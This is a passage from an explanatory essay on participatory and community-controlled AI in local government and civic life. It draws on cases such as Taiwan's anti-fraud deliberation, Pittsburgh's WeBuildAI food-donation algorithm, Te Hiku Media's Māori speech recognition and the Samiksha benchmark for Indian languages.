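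If the characters fail to agree, KITA AI reports the disagreement and the reasons on each side, which is sensible for a council that wants to know where a plan will meet resistance. However, the tests Mayoral-Macau and colleagues describe only generated proposals and reran past policy debates. They report no trial with real stakeholders and warn against treating the output as a consultation with the population. The simulated farmer may also reflect an outsider's idea of a farmer, as in the earlier experiments on models that imitated social groups. The council could use such a debate to prepare questions for real farmers, but it would still have to consult them.

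### How Taiwan dealt with scam advertisements

Governments mostly use AI for more routine tasks. A joint study by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, examined 50 cases from 22 democratic countries (Bertelsmann Stiftung, 2026). The most common uses were analysing and summarising contributions, answering residents' questions, and translation. In Cambridge, in the United Kingdom, an AI tool cut the time needed to analyse written consultation responses by about half. In Finland, the innovation agency Sitra drew more than 18,000 people into a national consultation through the voting tool Polis. These figures don't measure whether a rare comment reached an official or changed a decision, only speed and turnout.

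One public deliberation in Taiwan can be traced through to a law. By early 2024, fraudsters were buying social media advertisements that used the faces of well-known people to promote fake investments. The Ministry of Digital Affairs, then led by Audrey Tang, texted 200,000 randomly chosen people, inviting them to a discussion. It then selected about 450 volunteers who together resembled the population.

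Participants met online for a day in March 2024, in groups of about ten. Software developed at Stanford University kept a queue of speakers and prompted people who had said little. Language models then helped summarise the discussions. According to Tang, one group proposed that platforms verify who is behind each advertisement, and another proposed that a platform share liability when somebody loses money to an advertiser it never verified. Tang has said that more than 85% of participants supported the resulting package.

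In July 2024, Taiwan's legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires large advertising platforms to verify advertisers and disclose who paid for an advertisement. Platforms that fail in certain duties can also be jointly liable for victims' losses. The groups' main ideas therefore became law within about four months. The assembly was only partly responsible, since public pressure to act against fraud was already strong, but it gave legislators evidence that ordinary people would accept strict rules.

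The subject was also unusually easy for a majority and a minority to agree on, because hardly anybody defends fraudulent advertisements. A dispute over land would be a harder test. Indigenous people make up between 2% and 3% of Taiwan's population, so a representative sample of 450 would include only about a dozen, roughly one for every four discussion groups. An assembly about Indigenous land would need to invite far more than their proportional share.

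### What Bowling Green asked its residents

Bowling Green, Kentucky, held an online consultation that was open to anyone. Surrounding Warren County expects its population to roughly double by 2050, and local leaders wanted residents' ideas for a long-term plan. For about a month in early 2025, people could propose ideas anonymously and vote on other people's through Polis. By the organisers' count, nearly 8,000 people took part, equivalent to about a tenth of the city's population. They contributed some 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes.

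Jigsaw, a unit of Google, used its language models to sort the ideas into topics and summarise where residents agreed and disagreed. More than half of the ideas had the support of at least 80% of those who voted on them. Residents wanted more medical specialists nearby, for example, and new uses for empty shops. The results then went to volunteer working groups preparing proposals for the plan. The votes were advisory, so officials did not have to adopt popular ideas.

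The consultation worked well for finding out what most participants would welcome. Few public meetings attract 8,000 people, and the agreement on practical matters was useful to planners. It was less suited to finding out what a small community needs. A million votes on 4,000 ideas is about 250 votes per idea, so a community with 2% of the votes would cast around five on a typical idea. All five could be against it, and the idea could still easily pass 80% support. Because people chose whether to take part, their views may also differ from those of residents who didn't.

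### What summaries leave out

When officials can't read every public comment, they depend on a summary. *When Models Disagree* (2026) examines 1,260 comments on a US rule about what shops must stock if they accept food benefits. It argues that the risk goes beyond factual errors, because a summary also affects which themes officials believe the comments contain and whether different views remain distinct.

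*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measured how well summaries by 18 language models covered minority opinions. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI has changed people's lives. They asked each participant whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. A smaller model, trained on people's ratings of summaries, then gave each summary a score from 0 to 1 for how well it represented each opinion.

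Every model represented self-described minority opinions less well than the rest. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. Opinions that software identified as unusual in content also scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower on average. For randomly chosen opinions, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the difference in group sizes doesn't explain the result.

The gap of 0.08 is larger than the difference between the overall scores of the best and worst models in the study, which was only about 0.07, so choosing a better model would not necessarily make up for the loss. Giving the models more opinions didn't help much either, since their summaries stopped improving at around 100.

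The scoring model is the weakest part of this evidence. Its scores correlated with human judgments at only about 0.48, although this was far better than the general-purpose models. People who thought they were in a minority also often expressed uncertainty, and a hesitant opinion is harder to match to any summary. Of the opinions that either method classed as minority views, fewer than 10% were classed that way by both, so "minority" meant two quite different things. Neither method covered ethnic, religious or local minorities.

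Some omissions are reasonable. A summary of 1,000 opinions can leave out an unusual one from a person who uses AI to help ferment kombucha. Leaving out the one herder who points out that the proposed diversion for cars crosses a meadow that floods in spring would be much worse. Counting how many people make a comment is a good way to gauge how widely they share a value, but it does little to show whether a warning is correct.

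A council can reduce this risk by asking the model for two documents. The first would summarise opinions and state how common each one is. The second would list every distinct factual claim and every report of harm, however rare, with the number of the comment it came from. Staff could check the claims, and residents could look up their own comments to see whether the model had missed anything.

### Who is absent

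Even a perfect summary covers only the people who contributed. Bertelsmann Stiftung lists new forms of digital exclusion among the risks of using AI in participation. In the town, the old man who crosses the meadow to reach his house may not have an internet connection, and a herder may be out with his animals on the evening of the meeting. A member of staff could visit them and record what they say in their own dialect, then have it transcribed, translated and entered alongside the written comments.

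It would be a mistake to have a language model write the comments missing from a consultation, because a council could end up getting its own opinions back. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' feedback on proposed US regulations with the comments people had submitted. Only 18–30% of the models' feedback matched human comments. The models' feedback was also more general, with fewer citations and fewer arguments from personal experience. For most models, it agreed most often with government bodies (up to 68% of claims) and least often with labour unions (as little as 26%). Telling a model to write as a particular kind of person didn't remove this skew.

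### Whether officials have to respond

People have more influence when officials must answer them. US federal agencies have to publish proposed regulations and invite comments, and courts have interpreted the law as requiring agencies to respond to significant comments, even those they reject.

Spangher and colleagues studied how 44 agencies handled 42.3 million comments submitted between 2016 and 2026. They grouped near-identical comments so that a mass campaign counted once, and used language models to match comments with agencies' responses. Depending on the agency, about 27% to 87% of these groups received a response. Agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they responded to, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. The rest received an acknowledgement or a response that was hard to classify.

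Some comments also appear to have changed the rules. Where an agency had added a provision to the final version, 26% of the matched comments had wording that the agency adopted directly, compared with 10.8% where it had modified a provision. Similar wording doesn't prove that a comment caused the change, because several people may have suggested it or the agency may have planned it already. Human checkers confirmed about 95% of the labels they sampled, so the overall pattern is probably reliable.

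Unlike a vote, the duty to respond to significant comments can require officials to answer a single well-supported objection from a small group, even if a million people disagree with it. At least seven federal agencies report using AI to help analyse comments, and if a summary omits a significant comment, the agency may fail in this duty without realising it.

The town council has no such duty unless national law or its own rules impose one, but it could adopt one for the street plan, for example by promising to publish every comment and answer each distinct objection in writing before it votes. If 200 residents wrote in, a clerk who spent two minutes on each comment could read them all in a day, so the town would hardly need a model to decide which ones matter. A model could still translate the comments, group the repeated ones and draft replies for the clerk to correct. If the council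 then voted against the farmers' objection about cattle, the farmers would at least have its reasons in writing and could challenge them at the next meeting.

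## Residents and workers as designers of public systems

A council that answers every objection in writing still makes the decision itself. Suppose the town also wants software to schedule which herds graze the upper meadow each week. It could ask the herders for their views, let them write the scheduling rules, or let them decide whether to have the software at all.

In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of public involvement by how much power people gain from them. *Position: The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) summarises her eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials try to educate or "cure" people and give them no influence. On the middle three (informing, consultation and placation), people may hear about a plan and comment on it, but officials keep control. On the top three (partnership, delegated power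 and citizen control), people share in decisions or make them themselves.

The ladder is a single scale, but shaping a design and being able to refuse it don't always go together. The herders could write every scheduling rule and still have no say over whether the council buys the software. The yearly meeting could also have a veto without ever seeing the rules.

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023) found that AI projects use "participation" for very different practices, with no shared principles behind them. The review covered more than 80 papers, and most of the projects went no further than consultation, according to *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026). Communities supplied information, or someone else spoke for them, while other people made the decisions.

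### Models that vote on food donations

A project in Pittsburgh went further. 412 Food Rescue is a charity that collects food close to its expiry date from shops and other donors. A dispatcher chooses which organisation receives each donation, and a volunteer drives it there. Dispatchers often chose whichever was convenient, and a fifth of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending more food to needier places could mean longer drives, and the staff were unsure how to balance need against distance.

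In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) describe the year they spent designing an algorithm with the people involved. The 23 participants were three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors, with one couple counted as a single participant.

The researchers chose eight factors from earlier interviews, including travel time, the poverty rate where an organisation's clients live, and the number of weeks since it last received a donation. Participants then saw pairs of fictional organisations generated by software and chose which in each pair should receive the food. For example, one might be ten minutes away in a fairly prosperous area and the other thirty minutes away in a poor one.

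After 40 to 50 choices, the software estimated how much weight the participant gave each factor:

score of an organisation = w₁ × travel time + w₂ × poverty rate + … + w₈ × last factor

The method is a close relative of the Bradley–Terry model, except that each participant got a separate set of weights.

Participants could also write their own scoring rule. The 15 who completed all the individual sessions compared their rule with the model learned from their choices, and ten chose the model. One man kept his rule, even though it predicted only 76% of his choices and the model predicted 90%, because he thought policy should come from principles and not from case-by-case decisions. A staff member found that her rule favoured poor areas while her choices favoured short trips. She kept the model because she thought it was more practical. Learning from people's choices can therefore preserve habits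 that a new system should correct.

For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the eligible organisations. The software combines these rankings using a Borda count, which gives an organisation more points the higher each model ranks it. All but one participant thought a group's influence should depend on its role, so the researchers averaged the weights participants proposed and divided each group's votes equally among its members.

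| Group | Models | Share of votes | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8 |

One staff member had about five times as much influence as one recipient organisation. Participants gave the staff the most influence because the staff run the service and know all of it. But a Borda count can let a minority's favourite win. If the staff's models ranked everyone else's first choice last, the staff's favourite could beat it with only 46% of the votes.

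The software shows the dispatcher the twelve highest-ranked organisations and how each group ranked them. The dispatcher then makes the final choice. Participants liked this because a person may know things that the eight factors leave out.

### Fairer allocations, and who was missing

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on records of 1,760 past donations. The half of the organisations that received the least would have received about 20% of the donations, up from 5% under the dispatchers. The Gini index, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 100 when one organisation gets everything, would have fallen from 68 to 42. Food would also have gone to poorer areas, with a median poverty rate of 21.6% instead of 18.3%, and the median trip would have been 5.5 miles instead of 6.15.

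Choosing organisations at random would have been even more equal, with a Gini index of 32, so much of the improvement may have come from dropping the dispatchers' habits. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence that participants' values made a difference, since random choice would not favour poor areas. But the researchers did not compare the algorithm with one designed by experts alone. The simulation also cannot show whether the pantries would have accepted the food or volunteers would have signed up for the trips.

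The evidence on trust comes from interviews, in which all the participants said that the charity's openness to different groups made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer and more trustworthy. But the participants had chosen to take part, and there was no comparison group. One volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to the factors she cared about most, such as poverty and access to food. The staff had assumed that volunteers mainly wanted short drives, but learned from the models that many cared as much about need.

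The people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues say that the charity did not have their contact details, for privacy reasons, and that recipients generally knew nothing about how the deliveries worked. Staff at the recipient organisations represented them instead. A pantry director may know her clients well, but she also has to keep the pantry stocked, so her interests can differ from theirs. All but one of the participants were white. The researchers planned to recruit clients and more people from minorities for the next version.

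### Pictures of public space in Montreal

Image generators can show residents what a new square or street might look like, but their images tend to reflect whatever was common in the training data. Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (*LIVS*, 2025) spent two years adapting an image generator with 30 community organisations in Montreal, including a Congolese community centre, an LGBTQ+ centre and women's groups. The dataset they produced, also called LIVS, succeeds an earlier one called MID-Space.

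The residents chose the criteria. In six workshops, 28 people looked at pairs of images of existing public spaces and described their reactions, which gave the researchers 634 concepts, such as lighting, seating and signs in several languages. The team merged these into 35, which participants ranked and refined into six: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity.

Residents, computer scientists and architects then wrote 440 descriptions of public spaces together, and GPT-4o added about 2,910 more. The researchers fed these to Stable Diffusion XL, an existing image generator. Eighteen participants compared the resulting images in pairs. For each pair, they saw three of the six criteria, chosen at random, and for each criterion they moved a slider towards the image they thought was better or left it in the middle.

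The researchers used these comparisons to fine-tune the generator with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs without a separate reward model. The method requires one winner per pair, so when a participant's ratings conflicted, the researchers chose the image that won on most criteria. Suppose a wheelchair user prefers the left image for accessibility, because it has no steps, and the right one for comfort and invitingness, because it has trees and benches. The training data records only that the right image is better. If the screen had listed safety instead of comfort, the left image might have won.

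The model then learned from everyone's winners together, which also averaged out disagreement between people. It drew clearer paths and more seating, which most people like. Although residents had named accessibility as a criterion, it did not consistently draw the ramps, tactile paving or multilingual signs that some of them depend on.

In *The urban right to AI*, a doctoral thesis on the same work, Mushkani (2026) reports that residents who compared the new model with the original preferred the new one in 700 judgments and the original in 300, and were neutral in 1,100. Neutral answers were most common for inclusivity and diversity, which are hard to see in a picture. The training helped somewhat, but about half of the judgments showed no preference.

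The published dataset still shows the disagreement, because it keeps the separate ratings along with details that participants agreed to share about themselves. Other researchers could use it to train a model for each criterion or group. Participants from some groups, such as people with mobility problems, typically gave images lower scores for accessibility or safety, and a single average would hide these differences.

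Mushkani's thesis also describes a project that keeps such differences in its results. Twelve people scored photographs of 20 Montreal streets, first alone and then in small groups after a discussion. Discussion brought their scores closer, but they still agreed less about inclusivity than about looks. A model trained on the ratings predicts separate scores for six identity groups as well as an overall score. This design is better for a city that wants to know who finds a street unwelcoming, but with only twelve raters, a group's score may reflect the tastes of a few people.

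### Participation as cover and as work

*Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane et al., 2022) warns of "participation-washing", in which an organisation invites people to take part to make a project look democratic but gives them no real influence. Even a sincere project can have this effect. Eight of the participants in Pittsburgh came to view the charity more favourably or sympathetically, partly because they saw how hard its decisions were. Lee and colleagues count this as a benefit, and it may well be one, but people can also come to sympathise with an organisation that has given up none of its power.

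One test of whether participants helped design a system is whether different input from them would have changed the result. In Pittsburgh it would have, because the participants' weights went straight into the formula, although a dispatcher could still overrule the ranking. If the town council collects questionnaires and then announces a grazing schedule, the herders can't tell whether anyone read their answers.

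Sloane and colleagues also argue that participation is work that organisers should recognise and pay for. Lee and colleagues paid $10 an hour for four or five sessions, and eight participants dropped out because their schedules or jobs changed. Participants in Montreal were also paid. There were five batches of 750 comparisons, and the organisers estimated that each batch would take about four hours. People with two jobs or small children are less likely to find the time, even if the system affects them more than most.

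Better pay would help, as would holding sessions at times that suit the participants. The design used in Pittsburgh also saves labour, because people don't have to meet about every donation once their models can vote for them. However, a model keeps voting the same way until somebody retrains it, so people would need an easy way to update their models when their circumstances change, such as when a herder sells his cattle and buys sheep.

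### Models built before anyone asked

*Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh et al., 2024) addresses the difficulty of involving people in the design of general-purpose models. People can contribute most when they are discussing a particular use in a particular place. A model that will write poems, summarise medical notes and answer questions about fences has no single group of affected people to invite, and any advice that everyone affected could give would be very general. By the time a town starts using the model, the developer has already chosen the training data.

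The work in Montreal shows how much those early choices can matter. Residents set the criteria, but they could only choose between images the existing generator could draw. If neither image had a ramp, they could not express a preference for one. The algorithm in Pittsburgh avoided this problem because it had eight weights and no general-purpose model underneath. The town could schedule its herds in the same way, with rules that a herder can read, but a chatbot needs a large model.

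Suresh and colleagues suggest organising participation by field, such as health care or journalism, at a level between the general model and each application. Towns with common land could maintain a shared test about grazing and fences, with answers that herders have checked, and refuse to buy any chatbot that fails it. Twenty towns would have more bargaining power than one, and the herders would not have to repeat the work for each product. The chatbots would still have the limitations of the underlying model.

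Public agencies could use their contracts to require AI suppliers to involve residents in design. Saxena, Chambers and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation*, note that most public agencies buy AI from private companies because they can't build it themselves. Amsterdam's procurement strategy requires companies to show how they will involve citizens, though the city is still testing how to judge their answers. Such a contract gives the city leverage over the supplier, but the city still decides how much influence residents have.

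### The legibility trap

Pandey and Saxena doubt that better workshops or stricter contracts will be enough. Borrowing Scott's idea of legibility, they argue that an agency can account only for participation it has recorded, in categories it chose in advance. It counts meetings and sorts comments by theme. The contributions that would limit its power most, such as a demand not to use the system at all, don't fit these categories and are left out of the record. The agency can then truthfully say that it consulted the community. They call this the legibility trap, and they base their account on 22 documents about three American cases.

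Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used an algorithm since 2016 to score families for risk when somebody reports suspected child abuse or neglect. According to a county document, officials sought input on the project at six meetings. Attendees included staff, service providers, advocacy groups and a judge. None of the documents lists as participants the families whose data the system uses, or records their objection that the system treats poverty as a sign of danger.

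The county's workers did have some power over the result. An independent study found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in the rate of cases selected for investigation. The workers who took the calls reduced it to 9% by considering each family's situation, which they could do because the county let them override the score. Giving workers this freedom can matter as much as including them in the design.

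In Detroit, the police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input. Residents campaigned against it for years, and one organiser, Tawana Petty, told the city council that the police were using a racially biased technology on Black residents. In 2020 the council voted to extend the contract. A 2021 ordinance required a hearing and a vote before the police could acquire new surveillance technology, but made an exception for "exigent circumstances", which the police could define. Petty described herself as "beyond exhausted". Pandey and Saxena regard such exhaustion as a harm in itself, which officials cause when they keep asking people to speak and never respond.

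Oakland's city council can't approve surveillance technology until it has considered a privacy commission's advice and found that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena attribute the partial success of this process to four things: the power to refuse the technology already existed in law, the reviewing body was independent of the police, the city had to justify the technology, and its use was reviewed every year. But the commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and a 2021 lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of withholding documents the commission had requested.

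The argument explains Allegheny better than Detroit. Pandey and Saxena rely on a radio station's report of the Detroit council's debate, not on the council's minutes, so the debate is weak evidence of what official records leave out. One councillor, who defended the contract on behalf of victims of crime, may have understood Petty and disagreed with her, in which case better records would have changed nothing. The three cases are also all from the United States and all about policing or child welfare, so they can't show that the trap is as general as Pandey and Saxena suggest. They say their argument would be refuted if a well-designed process held a public AI system to account without any outside legal authority.

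WeBuildAI does not refute them, because 412 Food Rescue is a charity and Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm only on past records. It does count against the idea that organisations always invite participation without letting it change anything, since participants' judgments determined the rankings. The trap is still easy to see in other parts of the project. The researchers picked factors that came up often and had reliable data, so a participant could give more weight to poverty but had no way to say that the charity shouldn't use an algorithm. Pantry staff also stood in for clients, much as service providers stood in for families in Allegheny.

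In a smaller and clearer example, the Montreal study told participants to leave the slider in the middle if both images were equally good or if neither was suitable. The form therefore recorded "both are fine" and "I would accept neither" as the same answer, and the training used neither response. This happened because the training method required a preferred image and the form had no option to reject both, not because an agency was protecting its power. Mushkani's thesis sensibly argues that cities should treat neutral answers as a sign that something needs discussion, but a separate button for "neither" would have given them far more information.

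A button like that would improve the town's grazing software, but the herders would still need a way to stop the software from being used. The council could adopt Oakland's conditions by committing to make the case for the software, let the yearly meeting vote before any purchase, and end the contract each year unless the meeting renews it. It should also pay somebody outside the town hall to check how the software is working, since the herders are busy with their animals.

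But the meeting's majority would hold this veto. If that majority ever switched off the chatbot too, the council would have to give the resident who wants her fence another private way to ask about her rights.

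## Community ownership of data and models

A veto would let the yearly meeting stop the grazing software, but the supplier would still own the program and whatever it had learned from the herders. Some communities want to own such systems themselves. This kind of ownership combines four powers, and a community can have any one without the others.

A community that controls its data can decide what to record, who may use it and for what purpose. A community of herders, for example, could refuse to let a company train a model on recordings of their dialect, but they couldn't easily remove the recordings' influence from a model already trained on them.

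Whoever controls the test of an AI system's success decides what counts as a good answer. If the herders write the test, a chatbot that explains title deeds perfectly but can't answer questions about the yearly meeting will fail. The supplier can still ignore the result unless a contract or law requires it to act.

A town controls a model when it has the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the right to change them, and a computer to run them on. A supplier can alter or withdraw a chatbot that the town rents, but not a copy on the town's own machine.

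The off switch is the power to stop using a system. It is the easiest power to use, because the council only has to take the chatbot off its website. But it helps little if the town hall has laid off the clerk who used to answer residents' questions.

### Te Hiku Media's speech recognition

Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand, has used all four powers. It has archived its broadcasts since 1990 and built a model that turns spoken Māori into text, partly to transcribe that archive. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* describes how the station, which uses the chip company's software, gathered more speech. Staff first explained the project to elders and asked them to come to the station and read phrases aloud. They also needed children, middle-aged people and second-language learners, so they launched a public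 campaign called Kōrero Māori. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up to read over 200,000 phrases.

In *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024) give Te Hiku's own account of how the recordings became training data. Language specialists transcribe and check each recording before it is added. They can remove offensive material and hold back knowledge that is not meant for everyone. Nine of the 11 people on the project are Indigenous.

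The team measures the model by its word error rate:

(wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the correct transcript

The error rate fell from 27% to 10% as the training audio grew from about 400 hours to 5,000. The team also switched to a newer model design in that time, so the extra recordings explain only part of the improvement. A more recent article, *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026), gives an accuracy of 92% for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English. Because Te Hiku chose the sentences for its own benchmark, the error rate is useful for tracking the model's progress but not for comparing it with commercial products.

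One update shows why it matters who controls the test. The model had been dropping text whenever a second person began to speak, so the specialists made an hour-long test from radio news, where presenters introduce clips of interviews. A new version handled changes of speaker better and had a lower error rate. But many native speakers in the region pronounce "wh" as "h", saying "hakarongo" for *whakarongo* ("to listen"). Earlier versions had spelled such words correctly, while the new one sometimes wrote *whakamua* ("forward") as "haka mua", which makes no sense.

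The team refused to release the new version. Te Hiku answers to the five tribes of the Far North, and a model that couldn't recognise their way of speaking was unacceptable whatever its overall score. The new version also confused *ko* and *kua*, two words that can open a sentence, but the specialists would have tolerated that because either word was grammatical.

The engineers suspected that 930 extra hours of English had taught the model to spell every "h" sound with an "h". They added about 90 hours of Māori with plenty of regional variation and more than 500 hours of artificially mixed Māori and English. The problem went away, and the error rate improved again. A company that judged the model by its error rate alone would probably have released the faulty version.

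### The licence and outside requests

Te Hiku shares its tools under a Kaitiakitanga licence (a *kaitiaki* is roughly a guardian). The *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers the recordings, the models trained on them and the tools built from both. Outsiders may get access if their intentions fit Māori customs and values. *How Indigenous Communities Protecting Data* (2024) lists uses the licence forbids, including surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data and building collections of Māori language data. Users have to sign a binding agreement.

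Under Te Hiku Media's licence for Kaituhi, its transcription service, whoever submits data remains its guardian. For recordings made in its pronunciation app, Rongo, Te Hiku Media itself becomes the guardian and may use them to improve its models, but only for purposes that fit the licence and support the language.

Te Hiku gets more outside requests than it can handle. Its page *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* explains that it gives Indigenous communities priority and directs others to published material, including a guide to writing their own stewardship licence. According to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, Te Hiku's partnerships with outside agencies fall under the Kaitiakitanga License.

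A licence binds only the people who accept it. Te Hiku has evaluated Whisper, a multilingual speech model from OpenAI, and criticised it as a case of colonisation. Te Hiku can keep OpenAI away from its own archive, but it can't use the licence to stop a company from training a model on Māori recordings found elsewhere on the web. Preventing that would require a law or the company's willingness to ask permission first.

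Te Hiku's practice resembles the CARE principles for Indigenous data governance, which an international group of Indigenous researchers and data specialists published in 2019:

- Collective benefit: Indigenous peoples should be able to benefit from the data as peoples.
- Authority to control: they have rights and interests in data about them, and their own institutions should be able to govern it.
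- Responsibility: anyone who works with the data must show how it supports the people's self-determination and benefits them.
- Ethics: the people's rights and wellbeing should be the main concern at every stage, including later uses of the data.

The group wrote CARE to complement FAIR, an earlier set of principles for making data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A researcher could fully comply with FAIR by publishing every herder's recording for anyone to download, but under CARE the researcher would first have to find out whether the herders wanted that.

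Māori also have their own principles. *Data sovereignty*, a guide from the New Zealand polytechnic Wintec, lists the six that the network Te Mana Raraunga published in 2018: authority, relationships, obligations, collective benefit, reciprocity and guardianship. Neither list settles who should speak for a people when its members disagree.

### Samiksha, a community test for India

Many communities could help write a test for an AI model, though few can build a model themselves. The Collective Intelligence Project, which worked on Anthropic's public constitution, developed such a test, Samiksha, with Microsoft Research India and Karya, an organisation that pays people in poorer Indian communities for data work.

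The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* gives an example of what ordinary tests miss. A woman tells a chatbot, in a mix of Hindi and English, that her husband sometimes hits her. She wants to be safe but doesn't want him in jail. The chatbot replies in English, citing the domestic violence law. A reply informed by Indian helpline staff and legal groups would give her a confidential helpline number and explain that a protection order is different from sending him to prison.

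*Samiksha*, by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, bases its test on interviews with 14 civil society organisations working in health, law, finance and education, half of which already ran chatbots. The researchers grouped what they heard into themes such as maternal health, loans and inheritance. Karya then paid native speakers to write questions they would ask themselves, and language experts rejected any that sounded like exam questions. This produced 23,785 questions in Indian English, Assamese, Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Punjabi, Tamil and Telugu.

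The organisations also described good and bad answers, which the researchers turned into four criteria: content, language, trustworthiness and understanding of the local context. Answers get a score from 1 to 3 on each criterion. For content and language, an answer gets 3 if it has no faults, 2 if it has one, and 1 if it has two or more. Communities supplied the questions and much of the substance of the criteria, but the researchers decided the final form. Karya paid its workers well above the minimum wage, while the civil society organisations received nothing for their time.

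Native speakers rated 14 models. When they scored one answer at a time, OpenAI's GPT-5 came last with an average of 2.43, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Instruct came first with 2.68. When they compared two answers, GPT-5 came second, behind Google's Gemma 3. Four language models acting as judges put GPT-5 first in both formats.

Bhat and colleagues call the disagreement between people and automated judges the "GPT-5 paradox" and consider it a reason for caution about automated testing. But people's own judgments also differed depending on whether they rated one answer or compared two. GPT-5's answers were often long, and the form for rating single answers penalises each kind of fault, while a rater comparing two answers may forgive a few faults in the fuller one. A community that wants to control the test therefore needs a say in the rating form as well as the questions.

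Models differed most in how well they understood local context. Some referred Bengali speakers in India to payment apps and labour law from Bangladesh. In a workshop, an expert from Nagaland, in the north-east, said that models kept recommending digital careers, while young people there generally want to train in beauty and spa work in bigger cities. Adding a location to the prompt might stop a model from suggesting Bangladeshi payment apps, but it would not correct the career advice if the model has never learned what young people in Nagaland want.

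The Samiksha test has a serious gap, because a wrong answer can score well if it sounds confident and local. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier pilot they ran in healthcare, where raters judged whether answers were factually correct. Raters who weren't experts found this hard, so Samiksha's raters instead say whether they would trust the answer. Eleven experts discussed a small set of answers, but none of their workshops covered law.

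The 11 languages are also among the most widely spoken in India. They include none of Nagaland's Naga languages, nor Santali, which has about seven million speakers. A smaller group could repeat the procedure, as people in Sri Lanka have done on a small scale, but developers have no obligation to act on the results.

### Small systems and archipelagos

In *6-Pack of Care*, Audrey Tang, the former Taiwanese minister behind the assembly on scam advertisements, and Caroline Green of the University of Oxford propose many small AI systems that a community can "own, inspect, correct, and switch off", instead of one powerful system for everyone. They call this approach Civic AI and each system a Kami, after the spirits of particular places in Japanese tradition.

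The "pack" has six principles. A system should draw on what people close to a problem see (attentiveness), have someone accountable for it (responsibility) and work in practice (competence). The people it affects should be able to force repairs (responsiveness). It should reward cooperation and let people leave (solidarity), and it should stay local and have an end date (symbiosis).

A Kami for the town's meadows might hold the grazing rules, the boundaries and the minutes of each yearly meeting, and do nothing else. Its mistakes would be easier to find than a general chatbot's, and they couldn't spread to another town. But the resident's question about her fence involves national property law as well as custom. A system confined to the meadows would have to refer her to somebody else, and the meeting that owned it might not want it to send her elsewhere. Tang and Green concede that local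 scope alone does not prove community control.

Parts of the proposal already exist. Tang and Green offer instructions for running a Kami on a laptop, and for collecting questions and replying to each in writing. They have used the second method to answer 266 questions from 18 rooms. Their main policy example is the Taiwanese assembly, but a national ministry ran it, and no community owned the technology. It is still unknown whether ordinary residents would keep a Kami accurate for years.

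The phrase "archipelagos of local AI sovereignty" describes a similar idea for many communities. Each would have its own data and rules, and they could share tools without merging. The difficult decisions would be about the shared tools, such as who pays for them and whether a community may leave with everything it contributed.

Te Hiku is building something close to this. Its Papa Reo platform is meant to let smaller Indigenous communities make their own speech tools while keeping control of their data, according to the Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) cites a precedent for sharing the work, a project that produced translation systems for more than 30 African languages with contributors who had no formal training. Neither project is a network of self-governing chatbots, but they make sharing tools between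 language communities look practical.

### One model for a nation or region

Governments also talk about AI sovereignty, usually meaning independence from American or Chinese suppliers. Singapore has invested more than $50 million to develop a language model, according to Lawfare, a US publication on law and security. The national programme AI Singapore makes SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages such as Thai, Vietnamese and Indonesian. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence leads Latam-GPT with partners across Latin America. The model works mainly in Spanish and Portuguese.

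These projects can pay for data and computers that no town could afford. Anyone can also download SEA-LION's weights and adapt them. A minority language community could well make more progress by adapting a regional model than by adapting one built mostly for English.

National ownership still leaves the four powers with a national body. That body has good reason to begin with the most widely spoken languages, so a Quechua speaker in Peru may find that Latam-GPT can answer questions about her country but not in her language. The state can also be in dispute with a community. Some Mapuche communities in Chile claim land that the state has treated as belonging to others, and they may not want a state-backed institute to hold recordings of their elders describing it. *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty* (Mathieson, 2026) reports that Te Kāhui Raraunga, an organisation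 working for Māori tribal leaders, is setting up a data storage network independent of the New Zealand government.

| System | Data | Test of success | Model | Off switch | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku's speech recognition | Te Hiku and contributors | Te Hiku | Te Hiku | Te Hiku | In use, tested by its makers |
| Samiksha | Research partners | Shared by communities and researchers | Each developer | Whoever offers the chatbot | Test built, 14 models rated by people |
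| Civic AI | Community | Community | Community | Community | Instructions and small demonstrations |
| SEA-LION | AI Singapore | AI Singapore | AI Singapore, with copies for anyone | Whoever runs a copy | Several versions released |

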